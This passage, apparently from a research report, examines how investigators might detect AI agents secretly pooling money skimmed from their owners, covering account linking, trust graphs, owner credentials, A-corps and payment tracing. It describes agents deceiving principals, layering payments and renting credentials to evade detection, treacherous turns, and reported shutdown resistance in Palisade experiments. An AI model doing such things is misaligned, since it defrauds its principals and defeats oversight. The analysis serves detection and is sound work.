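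The investigator then has to decide how much weight to give each shared attribute. Suppose the controller runs its 2,000 accounts through 20 network addresses and funds them from 20 wallets, choosing an address and a wallet at random for each account. About 100 of the controller's accounts then share each address with 900 honest accounts, because the address belongs to a popular hosting service. Each wallet likewise funds about 100 of the controller's accounts and 900 honest ones, perhaps because a payment company owns it.

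Now take one account that the investigator already knows to be in the group. There are 999 other accounts at its address, and 99 of them are members, so a shared address gives only a 10% chance that another account belongs to the group. A shared wallet is equally weak evidence. But very few honest accounts share both:

| What another account shares with the known member | Other members | Honest accounts | Chance that it is a member |
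|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 99 | 900 | 10% |
| Funding wallet | 99 | 900 | 10% |
| Both, if honest customers choose them independently | about 5 | about 0.8 | 86% |
| Both, if one company supplies them together | about 5 | 900 | 0.5% |

Before the investigator looks at any links, the odds that a random account is another member of the group are 1 to 499. A shared address is about 55 times as likely between two members as between a member and an honest account, so finding one raises the odds to about 1 to 9. A shared wallet multiplies the odds by 55 again, bringing them to 6 to 1. If each link's weight is the logarithm of its factor, the investigator can add the weights instead of multiplying the factors.

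A shared value is stronger evidence of common control when fewer accounts have it. If the shared funding wallet belonged to an exchange that had funded a fifth of all accounts, sharing it would multiply the odds that an account belongs to the group by at most 5, even if the controller had used that wallet for every member. If the account also shared an address with the group, the chance that it belongs would be no higher than about 35%.

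Adding weights also assumes that honest accounts with the same address are no more likely than others to share a wallet. This could be badly wrong for agents, because the company that hosts them may also fund their wallets. In the last row of the table, a company does both, so all 900 of its honest customers share both attributes. Requiring a match on the wallet then excludes most of the members at that address but none of the honest customers, so the chance that a matching account is a member falls from 10% to 0.5%.

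After weighting the links, the investigator connects accounts whose links have a combined weight above some threshold, then looks for clusters in the resulting graph. The threshold is hard to choose. If accounts must match on both address and wallet, the group splits into about 400 clusters of about five accounts, one for each combination of address and wallet. If either match is enough, the whole group falls into one cluster, but so do roughly 36,000 honest accounts and any others linked to them.

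A better approach is to look for sets of accounts with more links than chance would produce. In this example, the same 20 wallets recur at the same 20 addresses, and each of the 400 wallet-address pairs has nearly six accounts, where chance alone would give one. Together the pairs contain about 2,320 accounts, of which 2,000 are members. Finding this pattern among all the addresses and wallets in use is a version of the dense-subgraph search described earlier.

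Someone then has to review the clusters, because families, firms and customers of the same platform share attributes for innocent reasons. A reviewer might ask whether the accounts have separate histories, or whether a known company explains the shared wallet.

### Linked accounts in agent registries

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a simple form of account linking to agents. They studied public registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, where agents have identities and others can leave feedback on them. An agent's owner or operator is not allowed to rate it, but an owner can easily evade this rule by sending money to a new wallet and leaving feedback from there.

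The researchers traced each reviewer's wallet to the address that first funded it, traced those funders the same way, and grouped reviewers whose money had the same origin. By this test, 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base belonged to possible coordinated campaigns. If those reviewers' feedback were removed, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have none.

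These percentages rest on a single attribute, so they may be too high. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as funders, but exchanges can also pay withdrawals from ordinary addresses. Unless an investigator excludes those too, unrelated customers of one exchange would look like a single campaign. Tracing the money back several steps adds to the risk, because one such address can link unrelated groups.

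The largest groups showed other signs of automation. Their reviewers moved systematically through many agents, reusing the same scores and tags. Common control seems the most likely explanation for these groups, but the evidence for it is weaker in the smaller ones.

Registration records can also link accounts to one controller. On Ethereum, 446 transactions that each registered several agents created 15,607 of the 32,343 agents, or 48%. A controller can avoid leaving such batch records by registering agents one at a time from different wallets. On BNB Smart Chain, only 22 of about 90,000 agents were registered in batches, and ownership looked much more evenly spread. This is weak evidence of independent owners, because one person can hold many wallets.

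### Ranking accounts by their links to honest users

A careful controller can vary the attributes used to link accounts, but relationships with honest people are harder to fake. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues used this idea in SybilRank, a system for social networks in which both sides must confirm a friendship (*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, 2012). A controller can create any number of accounts and link them to one another, but can link them to a real user only if that user agrees. If few real users agree, only a few links connect the false accounts to the rest of the network.

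SybilRank starts by dividing a fixed amount of trust among accounts already known to be genuine. At each step, every account divides its trust equally among its neighbours. After a given number of steps, an account's trust is proportional to the chance that a random walk of that length from one of the starting accounts ends there.

If trust kept spreading along the links for long enough, every account, including the false ones, would hold trust in proportion to its number of links. SybilRank stops much sooner, after a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the number of accounts. By then trust has spread widely among the honest accounts, but little has crossed the few links to the false ones. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of links and ranks the accounts by the result, so that staff can inspect those at the bottom.

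Defences based on social graphs limit how many false accounts get through, and the limit depends on the number of links between false accounts and real users (Cao and Yang 2013, *SybilFence*). As a rough calculation, suppose trust is measured in units such that a typical honest account ends up with one unit per link. A typical link then carries about one unit in each direction at every step, so 100 links to the false accounts would let through about 2,000 units over 20 steps. That is enough to make 200 accounts with ten links each look honest, whether the controller has created 2,000 accounts or 200,000. This assumes, as Cao and colleagues do, that the 100 links attach to honest users at random. Links close to the accounts where trust starts would let more through.

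This method works even when the fake accounts are not closely connected to one another, which is an advantage over looking for clusters. Cao and colleagues cite a study of 660,000 fake accounts on the social network RenRen, which found that the accounts did not form tight-knit communities.

SybilRank did well at Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, with 11 million users. Tuenti employed 14 people to inspect accounts reported by users, but only about 5% of those accounts were fake. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious were fake, as were almost all of the top 50,000. These figures measure precision but not recall, because fake accounts with many real friends would have ranked as less suspicious and escaped inspection.

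Such accounts may be common. *Íntegro* (2015) argues that attackers can befriend large numbers of real users with simple social engineering, which undermines the assumption that fake accounts have few links to honest users. The system it describes predicts which real users are likely to accept such requests and gives their links less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that the system achieved up to ten times SybilRank's precision when deployed at Tuenti. Because precision cannot exceed 100%, SybilRank's must have been about 10% or lower in at least part of that comparison, far below the 90% in the earlier results.

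The assumption is even less plausible for agents that trade. People have little reason to accept friend requests from strangers, but an agent that buys data or computing time may have good reason to deal with strangers regularly. If the links in the graph were payments, a controller could gain thousands of links to honest agents just by selling them something useful.

### Limiting losses without identifying the group

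AgentValve, the proposal by Zhang and colleagues for safer payments between agents, also uses a trust graph, but it limits the money at risk rather than classifying accounts. A buyer that relies on public ratings alone has little protection. Xiong and colleagues found that one maximum rating could lift the median rated agent above a score of 90, and the median fee for submitting feedback on Base was $0.0027.

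In AgentValve, each link carries a fixed amount of trust, measured in money. A payment goes through only if there is a route from buyer to seller, or several routes together, with enough unused trust on every link. The payment reserves that trust until the buyer gives feedback:

- Positive feedback releases the reserved trust and adds new trust from the buyer directly to the seller, equal to the payment.
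- Neutral feedback, or none before a deadline, only releases the reserved trust.
- Negative feedback permanently removes the reserved trust from every link on the route.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, honest agents extend trust to a dishonest group over two links, each worth 10 units. Every route from an honest buyer to the group must cross one of these links, so honest buyers can have at most 20 units at risk at any moment. The group's controller cannot raise that limit by adding identities or by giving its own identities 1,000 units of trust in one another. New sellers can get a first link from a designated trusted account by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the trust they receive.

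Dishonest buyers could also file false complaints to destroy the trust between honest agents. AgentValve limits this by requiring buyers to pay honest sellers before routing payments through them, and by capping the length of routes. If the cap is 16 links, dishonest buyers can destroy at most $15 of that trust for each dollar they pay honest sellers.

To test the limit on losses, Zhang and colleagues built a graph of 1,055 accounts from Ethereum transactions, treated parts of it as dishonest, and attached up to 10,000 Sybil identities. Under AgentValve, the amount that honest buyers could have at risk stayed the same as identities were added. Under two simpler systems, which added up either the number or the value of positive interactions, it grew in proportion to the number of identities. AgentValve's result follows from its design, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as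 intended.

The more informative tests measured how often AgentValve blocks ordinary trade. On the Ethereum graph, only 13% of sampled payments went through under the tightest limits on the length and number of routes, and 50% went through under the loosest. Another 44% would have failed under any limits, because the network did not contain enough trust to carry them. On a synthetic network of 8,192 agents with more links, every sampled payment went through under the loosest limits. AgentValve may therefore become practical only after a market has grown.

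It would also need to be cheaper, because admitting a common payment on Ethereum costs about 4 to 21 cents and the average x402 payment is worth about 26 cents.

The limit applies to the money at risk at one moment, not to total losses over time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if a buyer fails to notice a fraud before the deadline, the system releases the reserved trust and the seller can repeat the fraud. Sellers who do good work also earn more trust with every sale, which is a bigger problem for detecting accumulation. A controller could build up a large sum through 2,000 reliable businesses without AgentValve intervening. AgentValve also does not address agents that hold back part of their own principals' money.

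### One controller behind most of a market's sellers

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a used-car market with 12 AI sellers and 12 AI buyers, who had to judge the sellers for themselves over 50 rounds. A single controller ran 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the sellers, depending on the version. Its sellers advertised poor cars as better ones, and each wrote in a different style. When buyers' ratings pushed a seller's reputation below 0.3, the controller retired that identity and started a new one with a reputation of 0.8.

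With 3 false sellers, the controller received less than 5% of the market's revenue under all three buyer models that the researchers tested. With 9, it received 10–17%, much less than its 75% share of the sellers, so the buyers were avoiding most of the bad deals. They also became more cautious, and bids fell from about 10 a round with 3 false sellers to 6 with 9.

Instructions to be sceptical helped somewhat. With 6 false sellers, they reduced the controller's share of revenue by about 30% in the only buyer model with a reported comparison. Training a small model on the task raised its detection rate from 88% to 92%, but it still bought from false sellers 11% of the time.

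However, a buyer could avoid these sellers without knowing that they shared a controller. Each false listing was a bad deal in itself, and the false sellers' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 while honest sellers kept nearly perfect ones. The simulation also hid sellers' names, so buyers had little chance to link them. If the controller had sold decent cars at fair prices, buyers would have had no reason to avoid its sellers, and it could have taken a much larger share of revenue. The experiment is therefore better evidence about detecting fraud than about detecting shared control. It is also small, with three runs per setting.

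### Accounts with nothing in common

These links may all be absent when the accounts really have separate owners, each with their own phone, bank account and agent. A shared address would then be no more common between two members of the group than between any two customers, so its factor in the earlier calculation would be 1 and it would not change the odds. A trust graph would not detect the group either, because the accounts belong to real customers with real relationships and would rank as honest.

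Account linking can miss coordination between agents that have different owners, whether those owners have agreed to act together or know nothing about the coordination. It could also wrongly flag agents that are not coordinating but use the same model, hosting company and wallet provider.

These methods can therefore detect only one of the four cases that look alike from outside, that of a single controller. They may miss even that case if the controller has hijacked other people's agents, because those accounts keep their owners' devices, funding sources and histories.

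## What verifying each agent's owner proves

If every agent carried a credential that linked it to its owner, an investigator would not have to infer common control from shared wallets and network addresses. Proposals for such credentials rely on two mechanisms. Proof of personhood gives each person only one root credential. Principal binding ties each agent to its owner's credential through a link that others can check.

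Verifying owners helps detect coordinated accumulation only if each person is limited to one credential and each agent must show a link to its owner's credential. A controller who could obtain unlimited credentials could register 2,000 agents under 2,000 invented owners. If agents did not have to show the link, nobody could tell which ones had the same owner, even if each person had only one credential.

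### One credential per person

Some proof-of-personhood schemes apply Douceur's requirement of simultaneous tests to people. Participants attend gatherings held at the same time in many places, and each receives one credential because a person can attend only one gathering. A project called Idena has participants solve picture puzzles online within the same two-minute window. That works only if the puzzles are too hard for AI, which seems a risky assumption now.

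World ID, from the company Tools for Humanity, scans the applicant's iris, converts the image into a code, and checks that nobody has already registered with a matching one. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, so that others cannot link later uses of a World ID to the scan.

Biometric matching gets harder as a registry grows. If a scan wrongly matched one stranger in a million, an honest applicant to a registry of a million people would have a 63% chance of rejection. A stricter definition of a match would reject fewer honest applicants but would let more people register twice.

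Even a perfect registry would not stop people from lending or selling their credentials. Many agents also belong to companies, and one person can own several companies.

### What grouping agents by owner would reveal

In the running example, a member's monthly score averages only 0.5, but if one controller owns all 2,000 accounts under a single credential, an analyst can add up their scores to get a total that averages 1,000. If the scores vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of about 45, so this owner stands out by 22 standard deviations in the first month. Even with a correlation of 0.01 between the accounts' scores, the owner would stand out by 4.9 standard deviations.

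The signal weakens quickly if the controller spreads the agents over more credentials:

| Credentials used | Agents per credential | Average score of each owner's total after one month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 22.4 |
| 20 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

A controller who rented 200 credentials would escape notice at first, but after 16 months each owner's total would average 6.3. If the accounts really have 2,000 separate owners, grouping them by owner changes nothing.

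Moltbook had 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 known owners, or about 88 agents per owner. Counting each agent as an independent participant would have overstated the number of participants by the same factor.

Moltbook's link between agents and their owners was fairly weak. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform verified agents through accounts on X, formerly Twitter. One person can hold several X accounts, so counting linked accounts could overstate the number of owners. The count could also be too low if some owners never claimed their agents.

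### Binding Agent ID, step by step

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, propose a much stronger link. Their scheme uses hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file that change if anything in the file changes. It works as follows:

1. An approved institution checks the user's identity and issues a signed credential. The user proves to a program on a blockchain that the credential is valid, without revealing their name, and the program creates a public record with the user's ID and public key.
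2. The user's device computes an identifier for the agent from a hash of its program, a hash of its configuration file, the user's ID and a name. The configuration file includes a mathematical template of the user's face.
3. The user signs a request to register the agent. The blockchain program checks the signature and creates a record for the agent that points to the user's record.
4. Before a task, the user passes a face check and signs a permission that states what the agent may do and until when.
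5. When the agent deals with another party, it presents the permission and a cryptographic proof. The other party checks the signature, expiry date and scope of the permission, confirms that the user has not revoked it, and verifies the proof against the agent's registered identifier.

The proof in the last step shows that the user's face matched the template, that the configuration file is the registered one, and that the registered program carried out each step in order. It also shows that any outside data, including replies from a remote language model, came from the server the agent claims to have contacted.

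The user's name, face data, configuration file and messages stay private. The link between a user's ID and their agents is public, so anyone can group agents by owner, as in the calculation above.

Producing the proof is slow. On a computer with an Apple M1 chip, the face check took 15 seconds to prove, the configuration check 31 seconds, and each of three steps in a task about 40 seconds. Verifying took less than a tenth of a second. Those delays might be acceptable for a large purchase, but not for an agent that makes many 26-cent payments an hour.

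The scheme may also let one person hold several identities. Lin and colleagues argue that the identity check makes each user ID hard to create and traceable, but they describe no step that would stop someone from registering again through a second institution.

A more recent framework has a similar gap. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proves a "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance" theorem but explains that it covers only an attacker who pretends to be an existing agent. The framework relies on blockchain fees to discourage people from creating many valid identities, even though its threat model assumes that attackers can register identities at negligible cost.

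In both schemes, the owner signs a permission with limits. Ramil and colleagues give the example of Alice, who lets her agent make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. The system blocks trades above the limit or after the deadline. But if the agent secretly kept $250 a month, it would not violate either restriction.

The proof of correct execution in Binding Agent ID would not reveal this either. It shows that the registered program ran and that the language model's replies were genuine. If the model replied that the agent should hold back $250, and the program acted on that reply, the proof would still be valid. It would also be valid if the agent read a malicious instruction on a web page, because the page did come from its stated server.

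### The agent attribution problem

A credential shows who is responsible for an agent, but an investigator also needs to know whose goals the agent serves. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that when people can instruct agents privately, no observer can tell from an agent's behaviour alone whether it acted on its own or followed instructions. They call this the agent attribution problem.

The conjecture concerns posts on a social network. For each post p, let z_p be 0 if the agent generated the post autonomously and 1 if a human directed it. Let X be what an observer can see, namely the post's text, timing and community, and the votes and replies it received. The conjecture is that if owners can give their agents any private instructions before the observation period begins, z_p is not identifiable from X for an individual post, meaning that both values of z_p are consistent with the same X.

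For any post an agent might write on its own, its owner could have told it to write about that topic, in that community's style, at about that time. An observer would see the same post either way. Real instructions range from "be helpful" to exact dictation, but an observer who can't tell these extremes apart can't make finer distinctions either.

An owner could instruct an agent to make any payment that the agent might make for its own ends. So even after verifying the owners of all 2,000 accounts, an investigator cannot tell from the payments whether the owners agreed to form a fund or the agents formed one without telling them, and only the latter is coordinated accumulation.

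Although this argument rules out certainty, an investigator could still reasonably think it unlikely that 2,000 strangers would all tell their agents to set aside $250 and conceal it. That judgement relies on assumptions about what owners want, which the payment records cannot confirm.

Timing can provide some evidence of whether an agent acted autonomously. Zerhoudi and colleagues consider this more likely if the agent responds to an unexpected event faster than anyone could have written and sent an instruction. A slow response proves nothing either way, and even a fast one is weak evidence if the owner had given a general instruction in advance, such as to buy whenever a price falls sharply.

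Agents also sometimes reveal information about their owners. In a sample of 370,737 Moltbook posts, simple text searches found private information, such as credentials, locations or the operator's identity, in 26.8%. Such information might reveal that someone was directing an agent, but finding none would not show that the agent was acting without direction.

Groups of agents are easier to tell apart than individual posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues ranked agents by signals such as reputation and verified email, then compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%. The top group received 1.6 times as many upvotes per post and took part in twice as many communities. But nobody knows which of these agents were following instructions, so the comparison can't show whether either group was more autonomous.

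The conjecture assumes that observers have no access to the agents' instructions, and binding could help with this. In Binding Agent ID, the registered identifier contains a hash of the configuration file, and each step of a task produces a hash that covers the user's requests. If a court ordered an owner to disclose the file and the requests, an investigator could detect any alteration by checking them against the hashes. An honest owner could then show that they never told the agent to hold money back.

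This would work only if the owner kept the records and gave every instruction through the agent's recorded inputs. It would not reveal goals trained into the language model, because the scheme treats the model as an outside service.

### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib) draws a related distinction between two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties each action by an AI to a human principal, much as banks check their customers' identities. Thick identity sorts AI systems into separate, lasting units, each with its own coherent goals. A unit might be one running copy of a model, or a large collection of copies and different models working together. It need not be conscious, as long as it behaves as if it were pursuing those goals.

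Thin identity allows a court to hold a person responsible. But if the owner could not reasonably have predicted or prevented what an agent did, punishing the owner will not deter similar behaviour. Arbel and colleagues compare this with an employee who commits a murder for private reasons. Fining the employer would do little good if the employer could not have known about the plan. They therefore want the law to act on AI agents directly, for example by confiscating their assets. This requires knowing which agent to act on.

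Binding Agent ID provides thin identity, which links each agent to its owner. For 2,000 agents with separate owners, it would return 2,000 names. Thick identity would be far more useful to an investigator because it would show that the agents were acting as one unit with one goal.

Whether agents share a goal is much harder to establish than who owns them. Agents can create copies of themselves, divide work among different companies' models, and disappear when a task ends. Two agents might behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. Nobody can yet read goals reliably from a model's internal workings.

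### Algorithmic corporations

Arbel and colleagues propose creating a legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, to avoid having to measure goals. Humans own the A-corp and must disclose their ownership, and AI systems run it. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owners risk only what they have invested, except in cases such as fraud, where they are liable for more.

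Each A-corp has a master cryptographic key, which its owner gives to an AI manager. The manager can issue tokens with narrower powers to other AI systems, such as the power to make purchases of up to $100. Banks and other parties check the token before accepting an instruction, and the law treats every action under a valid token as the A-corp's own. Investigators can trace a token through the chain of delegation to the master key, and from there to the A-corp and its owner.

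Verifying each agent's owner provides thin identity directly. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to follow from incentives. In their proposal, A-corps hold the money and computing power that agents need for almost any goal. An AI system with broad powers over an A-corp could take its assets for its own projects, so a manager would grant such powers only to systems it was confident shared its goals, and would monitor the rest.

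Some managers would judge badly, and their A-corps would lose resources to systems with other goals, fall behind competitors and eventually run out of money. Each surviving A-corp would be one whose controlling systems worked towards the same goals, so it would come to behave like a single agent. It would have reason to obey the law even if none of its AI systems cared about the law, because paying damages would leave it with less to spend on its goals.

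A manager plausibly has an incentive to choose partners carefully, but it may not be able to tell which systems share its goals. It faces much the same problem as a human investigator, although it could run tests on copies of itself. A system with different goals could also pass every test and then take the assets once it had enough power, which writers on AI risk call a treacherous turn. Selection against careless managers may also be slow, since human companies can survive for years while their executives enrich themselves.

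A whole A-corp could make a treacherous turn, obeying the law until penalties no longer threatened it and then breaking it. Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent's need for resources, which writers on AI risk usually treat as a danger, also gives courts leverage, because courts can take those resources away. An A-corp could weaken that leverage by moving enough of its wealth beyond their reach.

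Competition among A-corps might also concentrate wealth in a few of them, an outcome sometimes called AI oligarchy. Liability for harm would not prevent this if they grew rich lawfully, and disclosing who owns an A-corp does not reveal how much wealth it holds.

### A group spread over many corporations

Suppose each of the 2,000 agents runs an A-corp for a different owner, and each A-corp sets aside $250 a month towards the same goal. Each A-corp might also have coherent goals, as the proposal intends. The ownership records would accurately list 2,000 unrelated people, but they would not show that the A-corps shared a goal.

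The argument about control gives reasons to expect that agents sharing control of assets will have the same goals, but agents with the same goals don't need to share control. Each member of the group can keep its own money and use it when the group needs it. This is safer for the group, since a court that seized one A-corp's assets would take only that member's share.

Arbel and colleagues accept a version of this limit. Some AI systems may care about what happens to other copies of the same model, and they say their proposal can govern such systems as long as the copies are inside the same A-corp. They cite experiments in which Palisade Research told models that their only copy was on one computer and that they would never run again if it shut down. Models that already resisted shutdown then resisted more. This might mean that they cared less about shutdown when other copies existed, but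 the warning could also have made any shutdown seem more serious. If copies do share goals, they could form a group across many A-corps without communicating.

Arbel and colleagues expect registration and funding costs to discourage agents from creating many A-corps. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But if each A-corp cost $100 to set up, creating 2,000 would cost $200,000, less than half of what the group accumulates in a month. If the owners are separate, each has already paid for its own A-corp.

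One AI system might also obtain the master keys of many A-corps, for instance by compromising the company that hosts their managers. Banks would check that each signature was valid, but by design they would not have to work out which AI system made it. The records would then lead to 2,000 owners who had done nothing wrong.

The audit trail would be more useful if the group shared access to its funds. A-corps can issue tokens to one another, so the members might let one A-corp spend from all their accounts. Each member's records would show only one token issued to another A-corp, but an investigator who combined the records would find that the same A-corp held all 2,000 tokens.

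## Following money between accounts

Ownership records cannot reveal a group whose members all have different owners. If the members pool their money, though, their payments connect them.

In the running example, the 2,000 agents might each send $250 a month to the same holder. No single payment has to be unusual, since the holder might be a company that sells data and the principals may have authorised their agents to buy it. But the holder receives $500,000 a month, and that total appears in its account and in the records of whoever processes the payments.

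Pooled money is much easier to notice than money that members keep. To detect 2,000 small shortfalls, an analyst has to forecast each account's honest balance to well within 50 cents. An account that takes in $500,000 a month stands out without any forecast, at least if it has no obvious business.

### Splitting and layering

The group can change the number, size and route of its payments, but the holder still has to receive the money. If members paid in instalments of 26 cents, the average x402 payment, each would make about 960 payments a month, but adding up the payments by recipient would still give $500,000.

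The group could also use intermediate accounts, or collectors, so that no account has many payers. Suppose each account accepts money from at most ten others:

| Layer | Accounts | Amount each passes on per month |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 2,000 | $250 |
| First collectors | 200 | $2,500 |
| Second collectors | 20 | $25,000 |
| Third collectors | 2 | $250,000 |
| Holder | 1 | Keeps $500,000 |

This group would be very hard to find in a network of a million accounts from the pattern of links alone, because it has only 2,222 links and no account has more than 11. The amounts are more revealing, because all 222 collectors pass on everything they receive and the later ones handle far larger sums than any member does. Layering also adds traffic, since the group now transfers $2 million a month to gather $500,000.

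The group could stop early and leave the money with the 200 first collectors, whose balances would look like those of small businesses. But to spend the money as one fund, someone would have to control all 200 accounts, and the accounts may then share devices or credentials, which account linking is meant to detect.

### The shapes investigators search for

Investigators of money laundering have names for the common patterns, and each also occurs in honest commerce:

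| Shape | What happens to the money | An innocent example |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-in | Many accounts pay one | Customers pay a shop |
| Fan-out | One account pays many | An employer pays wages |
| Gather-scatter | Many accounts pay one, which then pays many others | A marketplace collects from buyers and pays sellers |
| Scatter-gather | One account pays many, which all pay the same destination | A company funds its agents' wallets, and the agents all buy from one data service |
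| Cycle | Money returns to the account it started from | A borrower repays a friend |
| Chain | Each account passes most of what it receives to the next | A tenant pays a letting agent, who pays the landlord, who pays the mortgage |

Agent payments already have some of these shapes for ordinary reasons. Hodge found that a single payment contract dominated identifiable x402 commerce on Base in the first half of 2026, and that AI services later returned through a router for agents' payments. Both the contract and the router would look like large collectors to someone who saw only the links between accounts.

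Investigators can narrow the search by adding conditions on amounts and timing. A shop that takes in $25,000 a month spends it on stock, wages, rent and tax, so the money goes to several recipients at different times. An account that takes in $25,000 and sends nearly all of it to one other account within a day is more suspicious. Payment processors do this too, so investigators still have to find out what the account is for. A group could also avoid detection by making its collectors wait before sending the money on, or by having them run real businesses, though this would be slower and more expensive.

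### Money that never leaves a group

Researchers have tested tracing methods on public x402 payments, mostly to look for artificial volume, meaning payments an operator makes among its own accounts to appear busy.

When Ling and colleagues sorted the x402 payments on Base, they had to set aside most of the usual signs of manipulation. On a cryptocurrency exchange, an investigator might suspect wallets that trade around the clock, repeat the same amount, or share a source of funds. But honest agents do these things too, and the company that hosts them may fund all their wallets from one treasury.

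The researchers instead checked whether money reached anyone outside the payer's cluster of linked wallets. They built a graph from the x402 payments, the transfers that funded the payers, and the transfers out of the recipients' wallets. It is normal for a treasury to fund many wallets and for those wallets to pay the same seller. But if the seller then sends its revenue back to the treasury, the money has gone in a circle, and a genuine sale doesn't require that last transfer.

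In four clusters of this kind, the recipients handled a total of $779,489, and none of it left the clusters. In a much larger cluster, one funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. These wallets made 31.6 million payments, averaging about 1.3 cents each, to a single recipient. The recipient returned 98% of its $415,765 to the funder.

Ling and colleagues did not call that larger cluster's payments fictitious, because a little of the money left the cluster and the rest might be a platform's internal bookkeeping. This makes their count of fictitious payments hard to dispute, but an operator could keep its payments out of the count by sending one cent outside the cluster.

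To avoid grouping unrelated customers, they ignored funding from exchanges and other widely shared sources. They linked wallets through a common funder only if that funder's money went almost entirely to one operator's accounts. This rule could still link hosted wallets incorrectly. If every cluster based only on shared funding turned out to contain independent customers, the share of payments inside clusters would fall from 85% to 72%.

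Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that another filter, from the data firm Artemis, classed an average of 64% of x402 payments as "gamed" between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90% on the worst day. Artemis keeps the detailed rules secret so that projects cannot evade them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how many honest agents the filter has misclassified. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* reports that an Artemis analyst's filter reduced the total value of payments over one 30-day period from $3 million on the blockchain to $1.6 million. The figure being quoted for the same period was $24 million.

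Even the total before filtering is uncertain. Xiong and colleagues point out that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer that uses the same kind of signed authorisation. Ling and colleagues counted only transfers relayed by a known facilitator, which came to $44 million, while all transfers with that kind of authorisation came to $772 million. An investigator who examined only recognised agent payments could therefore miss a group that pooled its money through other transfers.

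Artificial volume also differs from accumulation in where the money ends up. The operator of the 337 wallets spent a net $6,917 to produce its 31.6 million payments, so it did not get richer from them. In a pool, the members' principals supply the money and the holder keeps it, so a search for closed loops would find nothing. If the 2,000 members had separate owners and sources of funds, this method would class their payments to the holder, like genuine sales, as reaching an outside party.

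### Scoring accounts by their trading partners

A search for closed loops can fail even against wash trading, in which colluding accounts trade among themselves to inflate volume without taking a real position. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two wallets that traded the same 7,291 shares back and forth about 90 times in half an hour. An apparently unrelated trader then filled one of their orders, which kept the loop from closing.

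The wallets were on Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens. Polymarket did not verify users' identities or charge trading fees, and traders expected it might one day give tokens to active users. Sirolly and colleagues analysed its public record of 67.7 million trades, worth $15.5 billion, from November 2022 to October 2025.

Their procedure gives each wallet a score between 0 and 1:

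1. The initial score is the share of the wallet's volume that comes from markets where it closed a position at least once. Closing a position means reducing it to 0.5% or less of its largest size since the last closure.
2. The procedure then replaces each wallet's score with the average of two numbers. One is its initial score. The other is the average current score of the wallets it traded with, weighted by how much it traded with each.
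3. It repeats this until the scores stop changing, which took 12 rounds on the Polymarket data.
4. In each market, it looks for a threshold between 0.8 and 0.99 at which the high-scoring wallets trade least with everyone else. It flags trades in which both wallets reach the threshold. If more than 10% of those wallets' volume involves outsiders at every threshold, it flags nothing in that market.

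Let x₀ be the list of initial scores and B the table of each wallet's share of volume with each counterparty. The final scores x then satisfy

x = ½(x₀ + Bx).

Two colluding wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other would both score 1. A market maker, which earns money by offering to both buy and sell, may also close all its positions and so start at 1. But if it trades only with customers who start at 0 and trade only with it, its score settles at 2/3 and theirs at 1/3, so a threshold of 0.8 excludes them all. A colluder that did 10% of its trading with such customers would still score about 0.94, which is above the threshold, so the procedure can detect a loop even when outside trades interrupt it.

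Graph neural networks similarly update each account's description repeatedly, using those of its neighbours. They usually learn from labelled examples how to combine the descriptions, whereas Sirolly and colleagues fixed the weights themselves and needed no labels.

The procedure flagged 24% of all shares ever traded on Polymarket. The weekly figure peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, stayed below 5% from June until late September 2025, and then rose to about 20% in early October. Sports markets had the highest overall percentage, at 45%, compared with 17% in election markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets. About 14% of wallets had more than half of their volume flagged.

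Nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades on Polymarket, so the researchers checked their procedure against evidence it had not used: direct transfers of money between wallets, which suggest common ownership. One network of 1,028 wallets linked by such transfers had traded $407 million and together lost $511. Its money came through a single wallet that had sent about $5,000 to each of six others. The procedure flagged 99.9% of the trading within this network.

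High-scoring wallets also behaved as wash traders would. Among wallets that closed positions, 44% of those scoring at least 0.9 typically did so within a minute, compared with 6% of those scoring below 0.8. The procedure doesn't use the time between trades, so this pattern corroborates the scores, although some legitimate automated traders are fast too.

An older algorithm looks for sets of trades that leave every participant's position unchanged. It found 27% of the volume that the new procedure flagged, while the new procedure found 81% of the volume that the older algorithm flagged. In the largest identified cluster, which had 109,142 wallets, the older algorithm flagged almost none of the trading within it, and the new procedure flagged 93%.

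These comparisons measure recall better than precision, and they probably overstate recall. The researchers found the clusters through transfers, similar names and unusual trading statistics, so the comparisons would leave out a group that avoided all three. The procedure also missed some groups that the researchers did find. It flagged only 9% of the trading within a cluster of 890 wallets that often left positions open after an outsider interrupted a trade. It flagged none of the trading in another cluster, where one wallet traded millions of shares but kept its position open until the end by always holding at least 3,000.

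Transfers can also be untraceable. When wallets moved money through exchanges such as Binance or OKX, Sirolly and colleagues could not tell who received it. Members of a pool could deposit money at one exchange and combine it there. The exchange would have a record of the pooling, but the public ledger would show only the deposits.

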